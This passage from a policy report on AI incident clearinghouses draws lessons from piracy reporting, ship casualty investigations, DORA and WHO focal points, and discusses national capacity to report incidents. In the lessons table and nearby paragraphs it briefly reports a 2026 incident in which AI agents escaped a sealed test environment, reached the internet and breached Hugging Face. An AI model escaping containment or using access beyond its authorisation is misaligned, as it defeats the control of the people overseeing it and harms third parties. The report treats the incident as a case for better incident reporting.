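The IMB has argued for a single global reporting system. At a meeting it held in September 2015, its director, Pottengal Mukundan, warned that a "proliferation of reporting centers" could confuse crews and put ships at risk, according to gCaptain's *IMB: Global Reporting System Needed to Curb Piracy* (2015). Industry representatives suggested that the IMB could take the lead.

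The IMB stood to gain from that proposal, but the argument has some merit, because a master with armed men in the engine room should have to make only one call. However, the confusion that participants described in 2023 was mostly about national agencies. ReCAAP's director at the time said that some countries have so many maritime agencies that masters don't know which to contact. Closing one of the two international centres would not fix that problem.

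Bateman wanted the centres to cooperate rather than compete, and their counts support his view. Each centre appears to have recorded incidents that the other missed, and the fall in robberies is more believable because both recorded it. A single emergency phone number could keep reporting simple for masters, as the IMB wants, and still send every report to both centres. However, some of the benefit of separate lists would be lost, because any incident not reported to that number would be missing from both.

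### From ships to AI models

As with piracy, a country doesn't have to join an AI clearinghouse for its incidents to be recorded, as long as someone involved has ties to a country that has joined. If Portugal had no focal point, for example, the hospital's case could reach the clearinghouse through the Dutch firm's government or the American developer's. But while a shipowner whose vessel has been robbed has little to lose by telling its government, the Dutch firm would have more to lose because it would be reporting a fault in its own product.

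A clearinghouse should also agree on a severity scale with any other body that counts the same incidents, and publish the facts behind each grade. Piracy should be relatively easy to grade, since the questions are whether the robbers had weapons and hurt anyone, but the two centres still reached very different figures for guns. The two reviewers who tested MIT's AI incident labels had trouble agreeing on severity even when they read the same reports.

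Matching reports would be harder for AI. Most merchant ships have a permanent IMO number, so an analyst can tell that robbers raided the same tug, *HK Tug 8*, and its barge on 3 August, 27 November and 25 December 2025. Even with that number, someone has to decide what counts as one incident. On 25 December, men in small boats came to steal scrap metal from the barge, left, and returned for more within two hours of starting the first raid. ReCAAP counted both visits as one incident. AI models have no equivalent of the IMO number. Developers update them often, and other companies sell them inside products under different names.

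The biggest difference between piracy and AI incident reporting is that a ship's master is usually the victim of the crime, while a developer may be reporting its own mistake. Masters report late or not at all even though they have little to hide, so a clearinghouse that relies on developers should expect longer delays and more unreported incidents.

In the 2015 dispute, the shipping industry objected to ReCAAP's suggestion that some thefts of oil cargoes were "insider jobs" in which crew members had helped the thieves. The suggestion added to the tension between the industry and ReCAAP, which hints at what happens when suspicion falls on the people who report. An AI clearinghouse would routinely have to question the conduct of those who report, because finding out what went wrong usually means asking what the developer did.

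AI incidents also have victims, who may report them sooner than developers do. Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 breach, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. A clearinghouse that accepted reports only from developers would have received its first report at least four days later. The IMB takes reports from ships of any flag, and an AI clearinghouse could likewise take them from any organisation that an AI system has harmed.

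## Delay between an incident and its published lessons

Singapore could warn nearby ships about the *Delta Maria*'s robbers without knowing who they were or how they had boarded. Lessons take longer than warnings because someone has to find out why an accident happened. Shipping has a separate system for this. Governments must investigate the worst accidents and send their findings to the IMO, but they have no fixed deadline.

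### The duty to investigate

The Casualty Investigation Code, which became mandatory in 2010, requires an investigation of every "very serious marine casualty". IMO's *Casualties* defines this as an accident involving the total loss of a ship, a death or severe damage to the environment. The duty falls mainly on the flag state. Under the older rule, a flag state had to investigate only if it judged that the results might help improve the regulations.

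Investigators look for causes and do not assign blame or liability, so this is a learning system in the sense used earlier. The flag state uploads its report to the Global Integrated Shipping Information System (GISIS), the IMO's online database. Some of its accident records are public, but others are open only to IMO members.

The Code asks only that states complete their reports "as quickly as practicable", according to IUMI (2026), the international association of marine insurers. A state that has published nothing after five years can still say it is working on the report.

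### Bulk carrier losses from 2016 to 2025

Bulk carriers transport loose cargo such as ore, coal and grain. Their owners' association, INTERCARGO, checks GISIS every year for reports on carriers that sink or are damaged beyond repair. INTERCARGO's *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report* (2026) lists 17 such losses from 2016 to 2025, not counting five ships that Houthi forces attacked. Seventy-one seafarers died. At the start of February 2026, GISIS had reports on 12 of the 17 losses. The time from accident to report averaged 23.6 months and ranged from nine to 44.

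The report that took 44 months was about the *Emerald Star*, which capsized in October 2017 after its cargo of Indonesian nickel ore liquefied, killing ten of the crew. Damp ore can behave like a liquid when a ship's motion shakes it, and the ship may then roll over. Before the report appeared in June 2021, the *Nur Allya* also sank with a cargo of Indonesian nickel ore, killing all 27 people on board. A faster report might not have saved them, because the danger was already well known. INTERCARGO counts eight losses of ships carrying Indonesian nickel ore since 2009, with 119 deaths.

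The 23.6-month average covers only the reports that exist. In order, those 12 took 9, 12, 14, 15, 17, 21, 25, 27, 29, 33, 37 and 44 months, which gives a median of 23. The other five losses had no full report:

| Ship | Date of loss | Flag | Full months without a report, 1 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yong Feng* | January 2021 | Panama | 60 |
| *Crimson Polaris* | August 2021 | Panama | 53 |
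| *Yong Xing 56* | March 2023 | China | 35 (summary only) |
| *An Yang 2* | February 2025 | China | 11 |
| *Glengyle* | April 2025 | Hong Kong | 9 |

Three of these have already taken longer than 29 months. The median for all 17 losses will be 29 months if the two recent ones also take longer than that, but as low as 25 months if China and Hong Kong file those two reports quickly.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each patient only for as long as the researchers could follow them. Applied to the ships, it gives:

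share still without a report after 27 months = 16/17 × 7/14 = 47%

One of the 17 losses had a report after nine months, which leaves 16/17 without one. The two recent losses then drop out of the calculation, because nobody knows yet how long their reports will take. Of the 14 that remain, seven had a report by month 27. The seventh report lowered the estimated share still without one from 54% to 47%, so the estimated median delay is 27 months, four more than the median of the filed reports alone. An average for all 17 can't be calculated, because the *Yong Feng* report may be years away or may never come.

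### Whether reporting is getting faster

INTERCARGO's average has been falling. The table combines INTERCARGO's latest figures, those in its *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2025* (2025), an earlier set that IUMI quotes, and a count in IMO's *Proposal for a review of the Casualty Investigation Code* (2024). A group of governments and shipping bodies submitted the proposal.

| Period of losses | Losses with a report | Average time to report |
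|---|---|---|
| 2010–2019 | 24 of 39 (62%) | Not given |
| 2013–2022 | 19 (73%) | About 28 months |
| 2015–2024 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 25.5 months |
| 2016–2025 | 12 of 17 (71%) | 23.6 months |

Some of the latest improvement comes from the way INTERCARGO counts. Its list covers ten years, so the five losses of 2015 dropped out of the 2026 edition. Two of them still had no report a decade later, and the reports on the other three had taken 29 months on average. With all five included, the reporting rate would have been 68% rather than 71%, and the average delay 24.7 months rather than 23.6. More than half of the year's fall in the average came from old cases leaving the list. A clearinghouse that publishes its own delays should keep unfinished cases in the count until it closes them.

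The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List has looked at all types of ship. Its article *Time to get serious over reporting casualties* found 363 reports for 753 very serious incidents since 2014, or 48%. By 2022, nearly 40% of these incidents still had no published report, according to *Flag states still failing to submit casualty reports*. A later article, *Flag states are slowly getting better at investigating casualties*, put the improvement over four years at 12%. These figures suggest real progress, though any count with a fixed starting year tends to rise as there is more time to report on the older cases, even if governments work no faster.

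Many of the reports that do arrive are poor. The same Lloyd's List article found that 38% of sampled reports did not meet basic requirements. In July 2026 an IMO subcommittee considered a review of 59 reports, 25 of which (42%) had inadequate or missing information (Bureau Veritas' *III 12 Summary Report* (2026)). Eight had a weak analysis of the causes, the part readers need most. If bulk carrier reports are typical, only about 41% of losses (71% × 58%) lead to a report of acceptable quality.

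### The *Wakashio*

INTERCARGO's figures also depend on what counts as an available report. The *Wakashio*, a bulk carrier registered in Panama, ran onto a reef off Mauritius on 25 July 2020 and spilled about 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil. INTERCARGO lists the report on the grounding as available on 21 July 2021, 12 months later, which would make it the second fastest of the 12.

The final report on the Wakashio was still pending a year after the disaster, according to Lloyd's List's *Final Wakashio report held up one year after disaster* (2021). Panama had finished a version at the end of 2020 and uploaded it to GISIS. A representative of Panama's maritime authority said the report was not public because vital information was missing. Mauritius still had the ship's voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, and had not released the ship's documents.

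Panama published its report on the Wakashio casualty on 18 July 2023, according to L'Express' *Comments on the Panama Report on Wakashio* (2023). IMO records still listed July 2021 as the submission date, and the IMO's subcommittee was not due to discuss the findings until 2024 (Lloyd's List's *Final Wakashio casualty report finally made public as third anniversary nears*).

Counting the *Wakashio* at 36 months instead of 12 raises the average for the filed reports from 23.6 months to 25.6, and the median from 23 to 26. INTERCARGO's list does not show whether the other 11 reports were public on the dates it gives. For a clearinghouse, the date that matters is when people who could prevent the next accident can read the findings.

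Panama's full report added little to the explanation of why the ship hit the reef. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Cites Improper Charts and Poor Seamanship in Wakashio Accident* (2020) shows that Panama had released preliminary findings within about seven weeks. According to those findings, the ship had left its planned course to get a phone or internet signal, and the officers were using a chart at the wrong scale. IIMS's *Wakashio report by the Panama Maritime Authority* (2023), from an institute of marine surveyors, found no "major surprises" in the version published three years later.

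The slower inquiries revealed more about what happened after the grounding. L'Express noted that Panama's report put flooding in the engine room within an hour of the grounding, which contradicted the Mauritian prime minister's office. In October 2025, more than five years after the accident, a Mauritian court of investigation published its report. It found a "culpable omission" by the local authorities, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mauritius Cites Lack of Safety Culture and Local Failure in Wakashio Report* (2025). A ship's officer could have used the first findings in September 2020, but a government planning for oil spills would have had to wait for the later reports.

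### Why there is still no deadline

Shipping bodies have asked for a time limit, citing the 15 missing reports from 2010 to 2019. The IMO's secretariat also proposed one, modelled on aviation's. Under the aviation convention, investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish a final one within 12 months. If they can't, they publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

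In 2023 INTERCARGO and others proposed a milder rule requiring each state to post the status of its investigation on GISIS and update it regularly. Some delegations wanted flexibility over timing, and the subcommittee chose a broad review of the Code instead. The governments and shipping bodies that proposed the review hoped to finish it in 2026, but the IMO began it in July 2026 and now aims to finish in 2028. The Code has not changed since it took effect in 2010.

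The governments that want flexibility have a reasonable case. A flag state may be late because it lacks trained investigators, but it may also be waiting for evidence that another country controls, as Panama was. Evidence can also be hard to reach, as with the wreck of the *Nur Allya*, which lay 843 metres down. Well-funded investigators can be slow too. The report on the *Iron Chieftain*, an Australian ship that caught fire in port, took 37 months. The American investigation of the *Dali*, the container ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, took nearly 20 months.

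A deadline for the final report would pressure these investigators to publish before they had the evidence. A deadline for status updates would avoid this problem, since a state can always say what it has finished and what it is waiting for. If Panama had been required to publish updates on the *Wakashio*, other governments would have known that Mauritius had the recorder and could have pressed Mauritius to release it.

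### From reports to lessons

Before a report on one ship becomes a general lesson, analysts from member governments and shipping organisations study the reports on GISIS between meetings, and a working group reviews their analysis at the annual session of the IMO's Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments. The subcommittee approves a set of short lessons for seafarers and refers larger problems to other IMO bodies. IMO's *Lessons learned* says this process is meant to ensure that every lesson is accurate.

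In July 2025 the working group analysed 39 reports. It found management problems in 22, poor safety culture in 20, poor risk assessment in 19 and training problems in 12, according to The Nautical Institute's *Casualties, fatigue and port state control at the IMO* (2025). The subcommittee agreed on 36 lessons (PortNews, 2025). A year later it reviewed 59 reports and approved 63 lessons, according to DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026).

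Because the subcommittee meets once a year, a report that arrives at a random time waits six months on average for the next session. Adding that wait to INTERCARGO's figure of 23.6 months gives about 30 months from accident to lesson, even if the analysts need no extra time.

Changing the rules takes even longer. The *Iron Chieftain*, a ship that unloads itself with conveyor belts, burned in June 2018. The subcommittee found in 2026 that existing rules set no standard for how easily such belts burn and do not require fire detectors designed for the spaces around them. Eight years after the fire, it had only proposed that another IMO committee take up the work. Some shipowners had by then installed heat detectors and water-mist systems, so companies can act on a lesson long before it becomes a rule.

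The slow process finds things that a single investigation would miss. Analysts compared 20 accidents in which fire extinguishers and other high-pressure cylinders had burst. Corrosion was the main factor in 14, and the analysts found no fault in the design or materials. An investigator with only one burst extinguisher could not have confidently ruled out a bad design.

### Two years of AI progress

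AI changes much faster than ships do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and their tasks are mostly in software. If that pace held for as long as an average bulk carrier report takes, the result would be:

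23.6 months ÷ 3.6 months ≈ 6.6 doublings

The time horizon would grow more than 90-fold, from one hour to over two working weeks. The fastest of the 12 reports took nine months, during which the time horizon would double two and a half times. If a report on the Hugging Face breach took the average time, it would appear in mid-2028 and describe agents far weaker than those in use by then.

Lessons do not necessarily lose their value at the same rate, because METR measures what models can do, while many accidents have causes that do not depend on the model. Progress also varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. The table lists some lessons from the Portuguese hospital and the Hugging Face breach, with a guess at their value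 two years later.

| Lesson | Value after two years |
|---|---|
| This version of the model confuses "pause" with "renew" | Little, if the developer has replaced it |
| These login credentials are exposed online | None, if their owner has cancelled them |
| Agents needed about two weeks to get from the first message to the internet | Misleading, since newer agents may be faster |
| A service that supplies software to a sealed test can also be a way out | High |
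| Staff on call need clear rules for when to stop a test | High |
| A pharmacist should check any automatic renewal of a paused drug | High |

The third lesson is the most dangerous to learn late. A developer who reads this lesson in 2028 might conclude that they have two weeks to notice an escape. Clearinghouse staff should therefore label any finding about a model's limits with the date and model version.

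Lessons from shipping accidents stay useful because the same accidents keep happening. DNV notes that deaths in enclosed spaces, falls from height and collisions still feature prominently in the lessons. In early 2026 the *Devon Bay* sank carrying nickel ore, more than eight years after the *Emerald Star* sank with the same cargo. This is also a reason not to put too much weight on how quickly lessons are published, because crews have known about these dangers for decades and still die from them.

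Developers can learn from their own incidents quickly. OpenAI says its safety and alignment work grew faster after the Hugging Face breach. Slow publication therefore mostly harms other developers, and the hospitals and companies that use the models.

### Reporting in stages

A clearinghouse can send out urgent information before it has a full explanation. Malta's ship accident investigators, the MSIU, label their reports by stage. Their *Accidents and Incidents Reports 2025* marks the report on a cargo fire aboard the *Grande Brasile* as "Interim" and others from the same year as "Final".

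The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms are more precise. Under DORA, a firm that has a major computer failure or cyberattack must report it to its national authority in three stages:

| Stage | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it | What happened, how the firm found out, which countries it affects |
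| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification, with an update once normal service returns | The extent of the harm, the systems affected, temporary fixes |
| Final report | One month after the last intermediate report | Root cause, permanent fix, costs |

The firm does not have to know the cause when it sends the first notification, and it must send the intermediate report even if nothing has changed. If it can't meet a deadline, it must tell the authority why. An investigation may still take a long time, but the authority knows it is under way.

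In the hospital case, the Dutch firm took nine days to connect the patient's bleed to its assistant. Under DORA's deadlines, it would send the first notification by day 10, an intermediate report by day 13 and a final report around day 43. If the clearinghouse got the notification at once and took four days to check it, other hospitals would be warned by day 14. In the earlier example, with a single full report, the warning came on day 18 by the direct route and on day 30 through the national office.

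The short day-14 warning might say that an assistant built on a certain model had renewed a paused blood thinner at double the dose, that nobody yet knew why, and that pharmacists should check such renewals by hand. The intermediate report could add the model version and the number of hospitals using it. The clinic in Brazil would need to know whether the fault lay in the model or in the Dutch firm's software, but only the final report would include that.

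The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses staged reporting, but its deadlines, like DORA's, apply to companies' reports to the authorities. A clearinghouse would also need a deadline for publication, or its reports could go unread by the public, as the *Wakashio* report did.

### Speed against accuracy

An early warning may be wrong, and a wrong warning can do harm. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected cause is correct. Let *B* be the number of injuries a warning would then prevent before the investigation ends, and *C* the number it would cause if the suspicion were mistaken. Warning early is better on average if:

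*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose that the assistant, if faulty, would injure 20 more patients before engineers found the cause, and that if it were sound and hospitals switched it off, delayed prescriptions would injure five. An early warning would then be worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. If the clearinghouse instead only asked pharmacists to check renewals by hand, that might prevent nearly as many injuries and cause almost none, so even a weak suspicion would justify it.

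The formula leaves out the effect of false alarms on later warnings. If a clearinghouse sent a warning every time the chance of a fault was just over 20%, nearly four in five warnings would be wrong, and hospitals would soon ignore them all. It would be better to advise switching off a system only when the evidence of a fault is strong, and to give milder advice in other cases.

Early findings are also hard to correct. In February 2021 the *Wakashio*'s captain reportedly told a Mauritian court that he had changed course to avoid a tropical depression, which brought the ship close enough for the crew to get a phone signal. Panama kept the original explanation in its final report. If it had accepted the captain's, the public would have learned of the correction almost three years after the headlines about poor seamanship, and he had spent much of that time in custody.

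An early notice about an AI incident can avoid much of this problem by leaving out who was at fault. Other hospitals don't need to know on day 14 whether a pharmacist approved the renewal without reading it.

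## Uneven national capacity and the gaps it leaves in the record

A warning on day 14 depends on an official in the country where the harm happened who opens the first notification and knows what to do with it. Many countries have nobody in that job, and others have an office that can't act without another ministry's permission. Incidents in these countries reach a clearinghouse late or never, so the pooled record is misleading about where and why AI does harm.

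### What a working focal point needs

| Need | What it would allow in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The Portuguese office can ask the Dutch firm for its logs and tell the clearinghouse without anyone else's approval |
| Technical staff | Someone can judge whether the fault probably lies in the model, the firm's software or the hospital's settings |
| Round-the-clock contact | A warning from Brazil on Saturday night reaches Portuguese hospitals before Monday's renewals |
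| Secure systems | Hackers can't get the patient's notes or the details of an unfixed flaw |
| Working languages | Staff can read the notes in Portuguese and write the report in English |
| Access to developers | The American developer answers the office's questions |

Round-the-clock contact requires nearly five people working 35 hours each to keep one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A small country might receive only a few dozen AI reports a year, which would leave those five with little to do. It would do better to assign the night shift to an office that is already staffed overnight, such as a cybersecurity centre.

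Regulators' ability to get information from developers depends partly on how much the developers want to sell in the country. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that national authorities in the EU can demand a provider's documentation, datasets and source code. A country of two million people that belongs to no bloc could pass the same law, but a developer might withdraw its product rather than hand over source code.

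### How uneven forwarding distorts the record

Suppose the focal points of countries A, B and C each learn of 100 reportable incidents in a year. A's focal point forwards 90% of them to the clearinghouse, B's 50% and C's 10%. Some of the incidents result from a model's errors in processing the local language, which are rare in A and common in C. The rest result from faulty software updates. Each focal point forwards the two kinds of incident at equal rates.

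| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| of which language errors | 20 | 50 | 80 | 150 (50%) |
| Reports forwarded | 90 | 50 | 10 | 150 |
| of which language errors | 18 | 25 | 8 | 51 (34%) |
| Share of the pooled record | 60% | 33% | 7% | 100% |

Countries A and C have the same number of incidents, but the record shows nine times as many for A. It also shows about twice as many incidents caused by faulty updates as by language errors, although the two causes are equally common. A developer that used the record to set priorities would spend too little on the languages in which its model does the most harm.

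Low forwarding also delays the discovery of new faults. If the clearinghouse opens an inquiry after three similar reports, a fault that injures people only in A would prompt one after three or four injuries, while a fault that injures people only in C would prompt one after about 30.

Suppose C's government then hires more staff. The next year, C's incidents fall to 80 and its office forwards 60% of them, so the clearinghouse receives 48 reports from C instead of ten. The pooled record grows from 150 to 188, while the true number of incidents falls from 300 to 280. Newspapers would probably report an AI safety crisis in C, and the minister who funded the extra staff might regret the decision.

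If the clearinghouse knew the forwarding rates, it could correct the total by dividing each country's reports by its rate:

90 ÷ 0.9 + 50 ÷ 0.5 + 10 ÷ 0.1 = 300

The correction is unreliable for C because each report stands for ten incidents. If C's office forwarded 13 reports instead of ten, the estimate for C would rise from 100 to 130, whereas three extra reports from A would raise its estimate only to 103. A mistaken forwarding rate could cause an even larger error. If C's office forwarded 5% of the incidents it knew about, rather than 10%, its ten reports would represent 200 incidents. The correction also cannot recover incidents that the national office never heard of, and this gap is likely to be widest where journalists also give AI little coverage.

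### Focal points in public health

The World Health Organization (WHO) has relied on national focal points since 2007, and researchers have studied them more closely than any other focal points. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 countries, require each country's focal point to be an office, rather than a single person, that the WHO can reach at any time.

According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, national officials have 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it might become an international emergency. They also have 24 hours to report evidence of such a risk outside their own territory, so if a country doesn't report an event, its neighbours may do so. If the WHO asks a country to verify a rumour, the country must respond within 24 hours.

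Officials assess an event by asking whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO. It must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, whatever the answers.

The WHO may use news stories, doctors' networks and other unofficial reports without waiting for the focal point, but it must ask the country concerned for verification before acting on them. If the country refuses to cooperate and the risk is grave enough, the WHO may tell other governments what it knows, but it cannot fine anyone. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff picked up public reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. They asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, later than the 24-hour rule allows.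 If the WHO had been limited to official notifications, it might not have known about the outbreak before then.

### What the health offices lack

According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, all but one of the countries bound by the Regulations had set up a focal point within a few years. This doesn't show whether the offices worked. Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, put 56 questions to all 196 offices in late 2019, and 121 replied.

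| Answer | Share of offices |
|---|---|
| Officials elsewhere in government must clear notifications to the WHO | Over 35% |
| No system for keeping the office reachable at all times | Over 10% |
| Inadequate information technology | About 17% |
| Has never notified the WHO of a potential emergency | 13% |
| Usually takes 48 to 72 hours to notify after deciding it must | 28% |

More than a quarter of the offices said they usually miss the 24-hour deadline. The true share is probably higher, because officials were describing their own performance and 75 offices did not answer.

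Packer and colleagues also asked what affects how promptly the offices notify. The most common answers were concern about how the WHO would use the information and uncertainty about how to report, both at 53%. Lack of authority was at 41%, damage to the country's public image at 40% and too few staff at 31%. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to report an outbreak from its willingness to do so, and these answers suggest that willingness is at least as large a problem as capacity. Only 5% of offices admitted ever deciding not to notify the WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

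The uncertainty is puzzling, since 96% of the offices said they had the expertise to discuss an event with the WHO. Perhaps officials know whom to call but not whether a particular event qualifies. An AI focal point would face this problem more often, because no laboratory test could confirm that a model caused the harm.

### Drills and real outbreaks

The WHO's Western Pacific office runs an annual drill in which staff invent an outbreak and test whether the region's focal points respond. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) analysed 16 of these drills held between 2008 and 2024. On average, the organisers reached 99% of participating focal points by email but only 64% by telephone, even when they could try alternative numbers, and 80% notified the WHO of the invented event.

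Goddard and colleagues conclude that notification has improved over time, but only 20 of the 35 participants notified the WHO in 2024, the second-lowest share on record. The averages also leave out offices that did not take part. In 2022, 23 of 24 participants (96%) sent a notification, but those 23 made up 62% of the region's 37 countries and areas.

The 2023 drill is the most relevant to AI because the organisers replaced the usual virus with a radiological event, which was less familiar to the health offices taking part. Only 17 of 33 offices contacted another agency or sector in their own country, and 14 supplied information for the WHO's shared website. A year earlier, with an influenza scenario, 21 of 24 had contacted another agency and all 24 had supplied information. An AI focal point would often face unfamiliar incidents too, because it might deal with a drug error one week and a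 bank's faulty credit model the next.

*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. The median time from the first case to an alert reaching the national authorities was eight days, and notifying the WHO took another three. The Regulations allow at most three days for assessment and notification combined, but a quarter of the notifications took nine days or longer. Some of the slow notifications broke no rule, because not all the outbreaks were serious enough to trigger the legal duty to notify.

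The median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days in 2017 to four in 2019, but notification slowed from one day to four, possibly because officials who hear of an outbreak on day 4 have less evidence than those who hear on day 14, and wait for laboratory results before telling the WHO. If so, better monitoring of AI systems could also make national offices look slower to report, even as the clearinghouse heard about incidents sooner.

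The median time to notify an outbreak was three days in low-income countries and two in richer ones. Impouma and colleagues found no clear effect of income on this delay after accounting for other factors, but their data include only reported outbreaks.

Uganda had the most outbreaks in the study, with 21. Six countries had none: São Tomé and Príncipe, Guinea-Bissau, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea and Eswatini. Together they have roughly 10 million people, compared with more than 40 million in Uganda, so at Uganda's rate per person they would have had about five outbreaks in total. Disease risks differ between countries, but a count of zero suggests that some outbreaks went unreported. Uganda has long experience of finding dangerous viruses, and its high count is probably partly due to good surveillance.

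### National AI authorities in the EU

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will receive reports under Article 73. Progress has been slow, and the published counts measure slightly different things.

| Date | Countries out of 27 | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 | Had notified the Commission of their regulator | ECO News |
| March 2026 | 8 | Appeared on the Commission's list of contact points | Marcelin |
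| June 2026 | 9 | Had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires | Future of Life Institute |
| November 2026 | 11 | Had made a final choice of regulator | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |

The first figure comes from ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) and the second from Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The last follows from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article which reports that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia still had no authority and that ten other governments had made only a provisional choice.

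The lists also disagree about individual countries. In June the Future of Life Institute counted Hungary among the nine that had finished, citing a government decree. Denmark's law had taken effect in August 2025 and Finland's in January 2026, but neither country was on the Commission's list of contact points in the spring, so a developer relying on that list would have found no contact for either country. Three of the eight countries on the list were still awaiting final approval at home.

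In the hospital case, the risk manager would at least know whom to contact. A Portuguese minister announced in September 2025 that the communications regulator would be the country's contact point. Several other governments have chosen their telecoms regulator. This is a quick way to meet a deadline, but such regulators may not employ anyone who understands prescriptions. Ireland instead gave the job to 15 existing bodies, each with its own field, which brings in expertise but makes coordination harder. In the health survey, only 55% of focal points believed that most or all of the relevant officials in other ministries knew how and when to contact them.

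None of the four counts measures staff. Article 70, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, requires governments to provide "adequate technical, financial and human resources" but sets no minimum. Staffing is also thin at EU level. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff for the whole EU, days before the office gained its enforcement powers over the most capable models.

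Countries that were slow to prepare have also delayed reporting in countries that were ready. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because countries were late in setting up their authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Denmark had its authority ready on time, but Danish companies still don't have to report to it.

### Plans in Southeast Asia and India

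Most countries outside the EU have less to build on. In October 2025, governments in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) announced a regional AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur, citing a shared interest in AI's potential and in reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). Participation is voluntary, and the declaration does not oblige companies to report incidents or governments to forward them. The network's value for reporting will depend on whether members with more expertise, such as Singapore, use it to help those with less.

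Academics, rather than the government, have proposed a more detailed plan for India. Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, point out that India has a national agency for cybersecurity incidents, CERT-In, but no equivalent for AI. They propose an independent ombudsman to run a national incident database. AI developers, AI users and ordinary citizens would submit reports, and some of the developers and users would be legally required to do so. Software would also collect Indian incidents from news stories, legal documents and existing databases. Regulators in each field would handle penalties, keeping enforcement separate from the collection of reports.

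The most useful idea for a clearinghouse is the structure of the database, in which regions and industries would hold their own records and the national body could search them when it needed to. A local office could no longer block a report by failing to forward it, but it could still fail to record the incident. Offices in a country as large and varied as India would surely differ in how well they recorded incidents. The distortion in the three-country example can therefore happen inside one country, where a national total would hide it.

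Raju and Ravindran want the ombudsman to audit the database regularly and to set deadlines for reporting, verifying and publishing incidents. They also propose a public register of AI systems that the government uses, such as those for welfare benefits and policing. An auditor could use the register to investigate gaps that forwarding rates alone can't reveal, such as when a system used in every state has produced incident reports from only two.

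### Audits of maritime administrations

In shipping, audits can show why a national office files no reports. Since 2016 the IMO has audited its member states under a mandatory scheme, normally once every seven years. Auditors from other countries visit each maritime administration and check its laws, staff and procedures, including those for investigating accidents. The IMO then circulates summaries of the findings without naming the countries.

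Some governments have ratified a convention without writing it into national law, and some administrations lack written procedures or enough qualified people to carry out their duties. These recurring weaknesses probably explain why some accident reports are missing from GISIS.

Audits can show whether a country has had no accidents or has nobody to investigate them, which a count of filed reports can't. They also show what kind of help an office needs, since money will not help much if the law gives the office no power to ask questions. But seven years is far too long between checks on an AI office. A clearinghouse could ask each focal point once a year for a sample of its case files and check which reports it had forwarded, how long that took and who had to approve them. Governments might accept this more readily if the clearinghouse kept the detailed findings confidential, as the IMO does.

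### Remedies for weak offices

The health survey suggests that one of the easiest remedies is a legal change. A government could let its focal point send a first notice without clearance from other ministries, and keep the right to review the full report. Officials would still fear embarrassment, but fewer of them could hold up the notice because of it. The WHO's members moved in a similar direction in 2024, when they agreed that each country must designate a national authority to coordinate the Regulations across government. Goddard and colleagues warn that countries need to define clearly which tasks belong to the new authority and which to the focal point. Otherwise, reports might have to pass through one more office.

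Countries could also share an office. Ten small countries would need nearly 50 people to keep separate desks open day and night, but a joint desk would need only five. Estonia's minister for justice and digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, went further, telling ERR News that the best solution would be a central EU oversight authority (*European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). Experts quoted by Euronews also favour a European agency (*EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, 2026).

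Governments as a group seem less keen to give up their own offices. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, took a position on a related question, the reporting of cybersecurity and data incidents. It wants to replace a proposed EU-wide portal with an entry point in each country, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A shared office also can't visit a Portuguese hospital or demand its records unless Portuguese law allows it. Small countries may do best to keep one or two officials with legal powers and local knowledge at home, and to share the night desk, the secure database and the technical staff.

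Investigators on loan from another body can help when a case is too difficult for local staff. The EU already has a basis for this, since national authorities can ask a scientific panel of independent experts for support and propose joint investigations with the Commission. But the local office must first recognise that an incident has happened and ask for help. The lending body would also have to check for conflicts of interest, because many of the people who could examine frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

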